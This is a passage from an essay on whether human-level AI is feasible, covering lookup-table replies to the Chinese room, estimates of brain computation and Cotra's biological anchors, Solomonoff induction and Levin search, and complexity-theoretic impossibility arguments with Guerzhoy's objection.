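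Shieber instead calculated how long a conversation a table could cover if it filled the universe. He generously assumed that every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, could store one bit. Speech at 200 words a minute carries about 17 bits a second, so each extra second makes the table roughly 100,000 times larger. At 37 seconds, the table would fill the universe. A universe ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the storage cuts the limit to about 27 seconds.

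Block had already answered this kind of objection. He was refuting a definition, and a definition has to hold in every case one can coherently imagine, including universes where matter is infinitely divisible and a table of any size would fit inside a head. That seems right about definitions. But someone who talks to a machine for an hour and wants to know what is going on inside it needs to consider only machines that could exist. For that purpose, Shieber is right that the memorising machine is no objection to the test.

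### What limited resources reveal

Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. The central distinction in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) is between polynomial growth, such as *n*², and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. If a program's work grows with the square of the length of a conversation, doubling the length quadruples the work. Doubling the 1,000-character exchange, however, squares the number of entries in the table, from 10¹⁴⁷⁷ to 10²⁹⁵⁴.

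Aaronson describes how several writers have used this distinction against Searle. They argue that the story of the room leads readers to picture a crude rule book, something like the table. Readers are right to think that a table understands nothing, but no table could produce the behaviour in the story. A program that did so within feasible time and memory would have to exploit regularities in language and in the world. The natural explanation for its small size is that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. On this view, a limit on resources is evidence about how a system works, because it rules out the simplest ways of faking the behaviour. Aaronson calls the reply extremely interesting but takes no position on it.

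*Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (Levesque 2009) describes a man who can't add and who uses a rule book to find the totals of lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A tells him to turn to the chapter given by the first number, the section given by the second and so on, until he reaches a stored total. It would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. Book B is a pamphlet with a table for adding pairs of single digits and four short procedures for working through the columns and carrying. A man who memorised Book A would only be looking up totals, but a man who memorised Book B would be adding, even if he had never heard of addition. What someone gains by memorising a rule book thus depends on the book. Levesque argues that no physically possible book would let a person converse in Chinese without coming to know Chinese, so the case of a man who memorises the rule book doesn't refute the systems reply.

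The analogy works better for reasoning than for meaning. Adding is carrying out a procedure, so anything that carries out the procedure adds. It is less clear that knowing what a word refers to is also carrying out a procedure, and Searle denied that it is.

The complexity reply applies to real language models. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each. Those weights could hold the plain text of about two billion 1,000-character exchanges, out of some 10³⁰¹ possible ones in English. A sensible reply to a truly new exchange therefore can't be a stored reply to that exchange. But many designs lie between a bare lookup table and a reasoning mind. Block suggested a hybrid of a modest table and a bag of tricks. McDermott replied that nobody had come close to making one work, and that anyone who did would be doing serious AI research. A model might also combine remembered fragments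 with shortcuts that work only on common questions. The strength of the evidence that a model does something better than this depends on how new and varied the questions are.

Aaronson himself used the table to answer Penrose. Because the table is finite, anyone who says that no computer could in practice behave like a person must claim that the program would take astronomical resources to run or to write. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to him that one could instead claim that an efficient program exists but would take exponential resources to find. These claims contradict the affordability and learnability premises. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence that an efficient program is impossible, and little hope that anyone could soon prove it impossible.

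None of this settles whether such a program would experience anything. Block imagined a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in her body. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so its work need not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. He thought that while the person was doing philosophy, the computer would only be calculating trajectories, though he admitted that his argument for this was incomplete. As Aaronson points out, anyone who extends the complexity reply to consciousness has to say that, of two programs that behave identically, one is conscious because it is compact. Compactness may show that a system uses concepts, but it is hard to see how it could show whether the system feels anything.

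### Why forecasts hardly depend on the answer

Searle's thought experiment assumes that the Chinese room's answers are perfect. He thought a system could have human capacities in some field without any intentionality, and cited his desk adding machine, which calculates but understands nothing. A program could likewise repair software without understanding it. Forecasts of an Automated Coder depend only on performance, so the dispute over understanding could directly do no more than slow adoption, if customers or courts refused to let a machine be held responsible for its work because they think it understands nothing.

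How a system gets its answers matters more when people use its test results to predict how it will behave in new conditions. Suppose a cut-down Book A holds the totals for only 10²⁰ of the 10²⁰⁰ possible lists. If the examiner draws every question from those lists, Book A gets full marks, and so does Book B. On a new list chosen at random, Book B is still right, but the chance that Book A has the answer is 1 in 10¹⁸⁰. Similarly, a model might repair bugs in public projects because its training text included the solutions, then fail on a company's private code. Skeptics who point to failures on unfamiliar problems have this sort of gap in mind. A forecaster can check for it by testing the model on unpublished tasks.

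## How much computation a mind might need

A program that simulated one brain would be far smaller than a table of every possible conversation, but it might still be too large for anyone to build. The affordability premise is that developers could afford both to train such a program once and to run it each time it is used. The earliest estimates covered only the cost of running it.

### Moravec's calculations from vision

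Nobody knew how much computation a thought takes, so Hans Moravec began with vision, which engineers could already partly imitate. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), he treated human vision as a stack of simple operations, such as detecting edges, each applied to an image of a million points. He took the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of nerve cells that performs one such operation, and assumed that the eye handles ten images a second. On those figures, human vision performs 10,000 of these operations a second.

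On a PDP-10, a common research computer of the time, even a tightly hand-written program needed at least 10 seconds for one operation on an image of 256 by 256 points. A million-point image is about 16 times as large, so one operation would take about 160 seconds. To perform 10,000 operations per second, the computer would have had to be 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times faster. Moravec reduced this factor by "an order of magnitude" because a general-purpose computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, then rounded the result down to 100,000. The same work in interpreted Lisp, a language popular with AI researchers, would have needed 10 to 100 times as many machines.

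Moravec compared AI to early aviation, in which inventors with weak engines struggled to find the perfect wing. He thought his colleagues were wasting effort on clever shortcuts that might not exist, and that electronics could provide the missing computing power in a decade.

Twenty-two years later, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, extended the method to the whole brain. The retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, makes about a million detections of edges or motion ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second (100 × 1,000,000 × 10). He estimated that the brain was about 100,000 times the size of the retina and so would need 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second).

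Moravec found support for his estimate of the brain's computing power in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the match adds little support. The estimate also allows each nerve cell only 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec admitted is probably too few to simulate a real one. It assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand cells do together.

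Moravec expected that within a decade supercomputers would be powerful enough to imitate a person, but he doubted that anyone would devote a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitating just one. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he forecast for the 2020s.

### Carlsmith's range for the brain

The most thorough estimate of this kind is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the figure.

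The mechanistic method estimates the computation needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. Suppose a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each receives one signal a second. If modelling a signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, the whole brain needs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Carlsmith found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible.

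Carlsmith's functional method, which is also Moravec's, starts with the computation needed to approximate a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this method less weight, partly because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and partly because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does.

The limit method relies on Landauer's principle in physics, according to which erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every step of calculation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do more steps a second than that. Carlsmith did not consider this argument conclusive, but several of the physicists and engineers he spoke to were confident of something close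 to it. The communication method, which he discussed only briefly, starts from how much information travels between the brain's parts.

Carlsmith concluded that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain. He saw less than a 10% chance that a program would need more than 10²¹. He also warned that his choice of experts may have favoured low figures and that neuroscientists have not reached a consensus.

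These figures estimate how much computation would be enough for a mind. The minimum could be lower, because a program need not work the way a brain does, but the affordability premise requires only an upper bound. A single chip in a modern data centre can run at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If a mind needs 10¹⁷, a hundred such chips would be enough, and a company could easily pay for them. If it needs 10²¹, each mind would occupy a million chips, and hardly anyone could afford to employ it. The computer would also need enough memory. Carlsmith mentions a researcher who simulated a brain without enough memory to store its 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights, and so had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

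Moravec's hardware forecast was fairly accurate. In 2020 a chip that ran at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second cost about $10,000, ten times his target price with most of the decade still to go. But someone still had to produce a program that could think, and training a network takes far more computation than using it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a network needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify an image and took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much, to train. Moravec had partly foreseen this in 1998, when he imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would do the training and copy the results into every robot.

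### The biological anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra examined the cost of training in a 2020 draft report, which she discussed in an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). She wanted to know when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so she used several quantities from biology as guesses and called them anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI trends, explains what each one measures.

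The lifetime anchor treats growing up as the brain's training run. It is the total computation a human brain does from birth to age 32. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the total is about 10²⁴ FLOP.

The evolution anchor is the total computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons, assuming that evolution had to search that long to find the human brain. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts the total at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, while other accounts of Cotra's work put it nearer 10⁴¹. Nematode worms are so numerous that the estimate leaves out every other animal.

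The three neural-network anchors assume a network that does about as much calculation per second as a brain. They then work out how long it would take to train, using the observed relation between a network's size and the data it needs. The anchors differ in the "effective horizon", which is how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the network has made it better or worse. Telling the difference takes almost no time for a network that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that is learning to run a business.

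Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the method, ascribes to it the round numbers of 10¹⁶ operations per second and 10¹³ training updates. With those numbers, training takes 10²⁹ FLOP if the horizon is one second, meaning that each update needs one second of experience. It takes about 8.6 × 10³³ FLOP if the horizon is a day, and about 3 × 10³⁶ if it is a year. Even a one-second horizon gives the network 10¹³ seconds of experience, which is more than 300,000 years.

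A sixth anchor based the size of the network on the amount of information in the human genome. Cotra weighted the anchors, reserving 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low, to get a probability for each level of compute that the task might require. She then projected how much effective compute the largest project could buy each year from trends in the price of computing, developers' willingness to spend, and algorithmic progress. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the probability that it requires no more compute than that project could buy that year. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, reports her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

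### After the lifetime anchor

OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, a tenth of the lifetime anchor. By 2025 the largest training efforts had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the anchor. The resulting models have succeeded in mathematics, but none can do everything that a capable 32-year-old does at a keyboard. A lifetime's worth of computation, used the way developers have used it, was therefore not enough to match such a person.

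One explanation is that the estimate of the brain's computation was too low. Carlsmith's plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second puts a lifetime at 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. At the low end, GPT-3's training used ten lifetimes of computation, while at the high end, the largest recent training runs have only just reached one. If matching the brain takes 10²¹ FLOP per second, a lifetime is 10³⁰ FLOP, and the largest runs are still 10,000 times too small.

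Present methods also learn less efficiently than brains. The neural-network anchors allow for this by requiring 10,000 times as many seconds of experience as a person has by the age of 32. On the one-second calculation above, training would take 1,000 times the compute of a 10²⁶-operation run. Part of the difference may be that evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain. The lifetime anchor leaves out whatever evolution contributed, while the evolution anchor counts all of it.

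The anchor may also measure the wrong thing. A model's training covers dozens of languages and the written output of nearly every profession, whereas a person learns a language or two, a trade and how to get about in the world. The same amount of computation would then give a model and a person different abilities, and there would be no particular amount at which a model should match a person.

We can't yet tell which of these explanations is right, and more than one may be. If the brain estimate is too low or training is inefficient, some larger multiple of 10²⁴ FLOP should be enough, although nobody knows which. If the anchor is based on the wrong quantity, no multiple of it is a useful estimate. Passing 10²⁴ FLOP without reaching human-level AI is therefore evidence against the prediction that this much computation would be enough, but it doesn't show that the true requirement is out of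 reach.

### Do brains and programs use compute alike?

Yudkowsky (2021), an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that no such estimate could have given a useful date. He presents the case as imagined conversations with Moravec, Cotra's employers and others. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects thinking machines to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to help, and he thinks they use computation just as differently.

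One of Yudkowsky's examples is the difference in speed between nerve cells and chips. A typical nerve cell can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of things at once and very few in sequence. A chip can do a billion steps a second in sequence. Sequential steps can always reproduce work done in parallel, but the reverse is not generally true, so some tasks that take a brain a great deal of computation should take a chip very little. Yudkowsky is confident that people who really understood intelligence could build a human-level mind with less computation than a brain uses. He therefore accepts the premise that the necessary computation is affordable and objects only to deriving a date from it.

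In his view, the date depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first of these. His cautionary example is Moravec, who he says predicted strong AI for about 2010. Readers who checked Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* objected that this was unfair. Moravec had estimated that a humanlike computer would need 10¹³ operations per second, a tenth of his later figure. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010, but a $1,000 personal computer to reach it only by 2030.

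Cotra's model allowed for growing knowledge by halving the compute required every two or three years. Yudkowsky answered that, if this were right, researchers using the techniques of 2006 could have matched any AI system of 2021 with about fifty times as much compute. But researchers in 2006 could not train networks with many layers, and a bigger computer would not have helped.

Cotra replied in the comments that she based her requirement for a given year on what a good team with an unlimited budget could achieve in two to five years, including time to devise new methods, rather than on what old code could do on a larger machine. She thought such a team could have matched the GPT models a couple of years early with somewhat more compute, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo several years early with significantly more. This answers the objection but makes the claim hard to test, since nobody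 ran those projects.

Her report also answered that by the time developers can afford an expensive route to transformative AI, somebody will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one, so the method gives a rough latest date even if it describes the wrong route. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, made this his main defence. His *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) calls the anchors the best method then available for a "best guess estimate", and a companion essay says that they bound the date but do not pinpoint it. He also responded to the comparison with watts. AI systems improve steadily with more compute, he argued, and they had begun to show insect-like abilities at roughly the compute of an insect's brain. If the same had been true of electrical power, he would have wanted a forecast based on power too.

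An estimate of the latest date depends on the assumption that the compute-heavy route would work. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, and suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3's design would stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3. Models have since improved a great deal as developers trained them with more compute, but developers have also changed their training methods, so nobody has tested his exact claim.

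### What went wrong with the dates

By 2026 most forecasters thought Cotra's median of 2052 was far too late, and she had already moved it to 2040 in 2022. Alexander attributes the error mainly to her estimate of how fast effective compute would grow. Her figures implied growth by a factor of 3.6 a year, but between 2020 and 2025 the factor was about 10.7. She was nearly right about spending and the price of chips, but she assumed that algorithmic progress would add about 30% a year, and the true figure was about 200%.

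Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work directly on a task nobody had yet managed. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like the one in that study, where researchers had already made the simplest gains.

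The growth rate has a large effect on the date. Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and the requirement at a factor of about 10¹². Growth of 3.6 times a year would close that gap in nearly 22 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in less than 12. When the analyst John Crox put the corrected growth rates into an updated version of the model, it gave 2030. The choice of anchor mattered much less, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. Using only a brain-sized network with an effective horizon of hours to days would have given almost the same date.

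Yudkowsky can fairly say that the mistake was about the growth of knowledge, which he had said forecasters could not plot. But researchers later measured that growth, and the corrected model gives a date close to what many forecasters now expect. This agreement is not independent evidence that the anchors are right, because the same rapid progress has shaped those forecasters' opinions.

The affordability premise still depends more on the size of the requirement than on the date. A requirement of 10²⁹ FLOP is 1,000 times a training run of 10²⁶, and growth of 10.7 times a year would cover that in about three years. If the requirement is 10⁴⁵, the same growth would have to continue for more than 18 years, and developers might run short of chips, electricity or money long before then. The blogger Nostalgebraist similarly complained that Cotra's model amounted to assuming computing would keep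 getting cheaper. Running a mind looks affordable on almost any of these estimates, but whether anyone can afford to train one depends on how much less searching a learning method needs than evolution did.

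## Whether learning can find the program

The learnability premise is that a general training method can find a thinking program without a theory of how thinking works. Something close to this has been proved for unlimited computation, but the methods in the proof try every possible program, which no real computer could do for programs of useful length. The premise therefore depends on whether training can find a thinking program without trying them all, which nobody has proved or disproved.

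### Learning with unlimited computation

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a way to predict any sequence of bits that some program could generate. In simplified form, it has four steps:

1. List every program that a chosen universal computer can run.
2. Give each program a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where *l* is its length in bits, so that every extra bit halves the weight. (A restriction on the programming language keeps the total from exceeding 1.)
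3. Discard every program whose output disagrees with the data so far.
4. Predict whichever next bit has more weight behind it among the remaining programs, look at the actual bit, and return to step 3.

Suppose the data come from a program of 1,000 bits. Whenever the prediction is wrong, the programs that predicted the wrong bit held at least half of the remaining weight, and step 3 removes them. After *m* mistakes, at most 2⁻ᵐ of the weight is left. The true program is never wrong, so its weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is never removed, and there can be at most 1,000 mistakes however long the sequence runs. Solomonoff's full version gives probabilities, and a similar limit holds when the data are partly random.

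Everything an engineer reads and types at work is also a sequence of bits. If the computability premise is true, some program generates the part she types, and Solomonoff's method would learn to predict what she types next without anyone having to know how engineers think. The method would make a finite number of mistakes, though that number would depend on the length of the program, which might be billions of bits.

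"Unlimited" has to mean infinite here. To apply step 3, the predictor must determine whether a program that has produced no output for a while will ever produce another bit, which is the halting problem again. A real computer can only approximate the ideal predictor by running more programs for longer, and it cannot compute how close the approximation is.

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the method from prediction to action with an idealised agent he called AIXI. Each program on the list represents a possible world that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. AIXI discards the worlds that conflict with its experience and weights the rest by 2⁻ˡ. It then calculates which plan would earn the most reward on average, takes the first action in that plan, and starts again. AIXI is defined so that no other agent has a higher expected reward under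 those weights.

That guarantee is weaker than the one for prediction, because a predictor sees the right answer after every mistake, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. The weights also depend on the choice of universal computer, since a program that is short in one language can be long in another. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unlucky choice can make AIXI assign a very high probability to disaster if it departs from some arbitrary routine. AIXI then keeps to the routine and never gets the evidence that would correct the error.

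### The cost of trying every program

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a version that a real computer can run. Levin search works on problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all programs side by side and gives each program of *l* bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computer's time. If some program of *l* bits would solve the problem in *t* steps, Levin search solves it in about 2ˡ × *t* steps.

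Theorists call this optimal because the factor 2ˡ stays the same however large the problem grows. But the factor is about a million for a program of 20 bits, 10³⁰ for 100 bits and 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 bits. A 1,000-bit program is only 125 characters long, or a couple of lines of code. A search of 10²⁶ steps, comparable to the largest training runs, would find programs of up to about 86 bits, or eleven characters, even if each program needed only one step to give its answer. With 10⁴⁵ steps, the highest figure for the evolution anchor, the limit would be about 19 characters. The running time of Hutter's computable version of AIXI grows exponentially in the same way.

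Aaronson traces the gap between a solution existing and anyone being able to find it to a letter that Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. Gödel asked how hard it is to tell whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. A computer could check all 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but for *n* = 1,000 the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before it finished. Gödel saw that a much faster method might exist, taking perhaps *n*² steps, and that a machine using it could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. His question became the problem of P versus NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Almost all complexity theorists assume that some problems in NP are not in P.

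If Kalai's suggestion is right, finding a thinking program is one of these hard searches, even though the program itself is efficient.

When a partly right program scores better than a wrong one, training avoids the long search that Levin's method requires. A lock with 1,000 switches, each up or down, can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts to open if it does nothing until every switch is right. If each switch clicks when it is in the right position, a thousand attempts are enough. Training a neural network resembles the second case, because a small change to a weight slightly lowers or raises the loss, and the training procedure can calculate which. Training works as long as small improvements lead most of the way to a good program.

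### A theorem against learning

Some theorists have tried to prove that learning cannot find the program. In 1992, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published an early result of this kind for a network with just two hidden units and one output unit. They showed that deciding whether any weights would make the network classify every example in a labelled list correctly is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for this problem would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) points out that this result applies to the worst case. It shows that good weights can exist without being easy to find, but not that they are hard to find in the cases engineers care about.

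In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) go much further and claim to have proved that nobody can feasibly create human-like thought by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many error-free examples as she likes from a source *D*. Each example pairs a situation, written as a string of up to *n* bits, with something a person might do in it. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that a suitable program exists, fits on her computer and runs quickly.

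The standard she has to meet is very low. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like in some situation, a random choice succeeds 5% of the time. Ingenia's program only has to beat chance by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as situations get longer. A margin of 1/*n*² would be enough, which is one in a million when *n* is 1,000. Her method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success also doesn't shrink too fast.

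The proof is by contradiction and uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source supplies strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues then reason as follows:

1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method.
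2. Give it the labelled strings, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour.
3. Run it several times, test the resulting programs on new examples and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, the labels are predictable. If it doesn't, they are not.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Ingenia has no fast method.

The claim of impossibility depends on the usual assumption about P and NP. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human-like only until someone tests it rigorously. They say it will be wrong in exponentially many situations and that no improvement can keep its errors small.

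### Guerzhoy's objection

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) places the flaw in the second step. *D* starts out as a source of human behaviour, but the proof requires Ingenia's method to work on almost any source that a computer could sample quickly. A method could learn from people and still fail on strings whose labels come from, say, a cryptographic function designed to look random. The argument shows that no method learns everything, which theorists already knew. The stronger conclusion would require a proof that human behaviour is among the things no method can learn.

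Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same proof then implies that no program could feasibly learn to classify the photographs, although programs have done so since 2012. It would also imply that no program could learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

Human behaviour is far more orderly than the output of an arbitrary source. Someone playing chess makes legal moves, and someone writing English mostly follows its grammar. A defender of the theorem might answer that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so their behaviour includes functions as hard to learn as any. Guerzhoy replies that people who work on paper write down intermediate steps, and a learner that sees those steps may have a much easier task. Without them the task can become unnatural. For example, neither a person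 nor a machine could learn to predict messages that someone enciphers with a secret random key, so failing at this is not a defect in the learner.

Guerzhoy argues only that the proof leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable, which seems right. The theorem also concerns the limit as *n* grows, and it gives no length at which learning must fail. At lengths that matter in practice, language models already meet Ingenia's standard easily. Only about one in 10¹¹⁷⁶ strings of 1,000 characters looks like English, so a random string would almost never be a sensible reply, but language models routinely write sensible replies. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail even this low standard, which is false for ordinary conversations.

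The dispute has changed little since. Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, continue to warn psychologists against mistaking AI systems for minds, but they don't answer Guerzhoy's objection. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which sorts skeptical arguments by the kind of limit they invoke, finds even those that can be formalized "far from admitting proof". The usual reasons are that the cognitive science is too undeveloped or that a worst-case result doesn't cover the average case.

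### Hard problems and patterned worlds

Walsh (2016), an AI researcher, made a more modest argument from complexity in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years but doubted that they would then improve themselves at a runaway pace. One reason was that even exponentially growing computing power cannot keep up with a problem if the computation it requires grows faster still, and no amount of power will solve an undecidable problem. Walsh conceded that much of AI consists of rules of thumb that work in practice on problems that are intractable in the worst case, but added that the quality of such rules also has limits.

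Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, makes the good reply that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve undecidable problems, and that there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. Yampolskiy also suggests that quantum computers, or machines more powerful than any Turing machine, would not have these limits. This suggestion is much weaker, because theorists don't expect quantum computers to solve NP-complete problems quickly, and nobody knows how to build a machine more powerful than a Turing machine.

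These limits apply to people too, which is what matters for the learnability premise. In an essay for Pebblebed, Keith Adams takes comfort from this, arguing that hard problems will limit a superintelligence just as they limit human beings. A machine can match a mathematician without a fast method for finding every proof, because mathematicians have no such method. The AI systems that proved long-standing conjectures in 2026 didn't need one either.

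Skeptics sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. If every way of labelling a set of objects yes or no is equally likely, no learner does better on average than any other on objects it hasn't seen, whatever the size of the set. For example, suppose a learner has seen the labels of three objects out of four. Two labellings fit what it has seen, one with a yes for the fourth object and one with a no, so either guess is right half the time.

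This rules out a learner that beats guessing without making any assumptions. It doesn't rule out one that does well in the actual world, because almost all possible labellings are patternless. A thousand objects have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings, and fewer than one in 10²⁹ of them has a description at least 100 bits shorter than the full list of labels. Solomonoff's weights amount to a bet that the world is one of the exceptions. Guerzhoy notes that networks designed for images succeed because their designs include assumptions that suit natural pictures. The 2021 survey *Impossibility Results in AI* also lists "free lunch" results alongside the theorems, for settings in which some methods are better than others.

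A general training method must therefore favour some patterns over others. Supporters of the premise think a broad preference, such as a preference for simple patterns, is enough. Their opponents think a learner also needs specific assumptions about objects, language or other people, which evolution may have built into the brain. The no-free-lunch theorems are compatible with both views.

### What evolution shows

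Walsh also argues that speed alone doesn't produce intelligence, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play a decent game. He mentions the opposing view that chess needs brain structures dogs lack, in which case the dog would need millions of years of evolution. But evolution did produce those structures in people without any theory of thought, because variants that left more descendants became more common.

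Many supporters of the resource argument treat this as proof that a blind search can find a thinker. It does refute the claim that only an intelligent designer could produce one. But it is hard to believe that the search was like the silent lock, because the human genome holds roughly six billion bits, and no process could have found a sequence that long by trying whole genomes at random. Many of the intermediate steps must have been useful in themselves.

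Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised the main difficulty in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Only thinkers can ask how thinkers arose, so everyone who asks lives on a planet where evolution produced them. Suppose that thinkers evolve on one suitable planet in ten, or on only one in 10¹² in a universe with far more planets than that. In either case, all thinkers who look back at their own history find that evolution produced them, so this fact alone doesn't show which case is real.

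The evolution anchor includes only the computation in a single history that happened to produce intelligence. If only one such history in 10¹² does so, someone who repeated the process blindly would need about 10¹² attempts, and even the evolution anchor would be a trillion times too low.

Philosophers disagree about how much people can infer from their own existence. On one view, people should favour theories that imply more observers, so their existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Critics object that this reasoning would let someone conclude that the universe is full of life without investigating it. Shulman and Bostrom showed that the strength of the evolutionary argument depends partly on this dispute.

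Human observers must have intelligent ancestors, however unlikely intelligence was to evolve, but their existence didn't require clever crows or octopuses. These animals therefore provide separate evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, and octopuses solve puzzles such as opening jars. The ancestors of birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago, and those of octopuses and vertebrates well over 500 million years ago, when their common ancestor had at most a very simple nervous system. Flexible problem-solving appeared separately in these lineages, so evolution probably didn't need extraordinary luck to produce it from simple nerve cells.

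All these animals inherited nerve cells or their precursors from a common ancestor, so they provide little evidence about how hard it was for those cells to evolve. None of them has developed language, mathematics or engineering. Only humans have, and because of the selection effect, we would observe that success however unlikely it was.

The speed of the last step is weaker evidence than it seems that the step was easy. The human and chimpanzee lines separated only some six to eight million years ago, but if a step usually takes far longer than a planet has available, then on the rare planets where it happens in time, how long it took is almost no guide to how hard it was. Similarly, a lucky guess can open a combination lock in the first minute whether the lock has four dials or forty.

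Developers don't have to repeat evolution's search, however. They start with networks of simple units, and they can select directly for the abilities they want, whereas evolution selected only for leaving descendants. They also have an enormous body of human writing. Even if the first thinkers came from an extremely unlikely accident, a machine that learns from human writing might not need another one. But that writing consists mostly of finished answers, and to think for itself, the machine has to recover the steps that people left out.

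## What a language model can compute in one step and in many

Recovering those steps would not help a network that could not carry them out. Complexity theorists have found that language models have a limit of this sort when they answer a question in one step, and adding weights does not remove it. If the same limit held no matter how the models reached their answers, the current-methods premise would be doubtful, because developers would need a new design as well as more compute.

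### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. Software divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists go through a stack of layers, about a hundred in a large model. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines the list at every position with information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms each list separately. A layer handles all positions at once, so chips can process thousands of tokens in parallel. After the last layer, the list at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token. Developers choose the number of layers before training, so the model uses the same number for an easy question as for a hard one.

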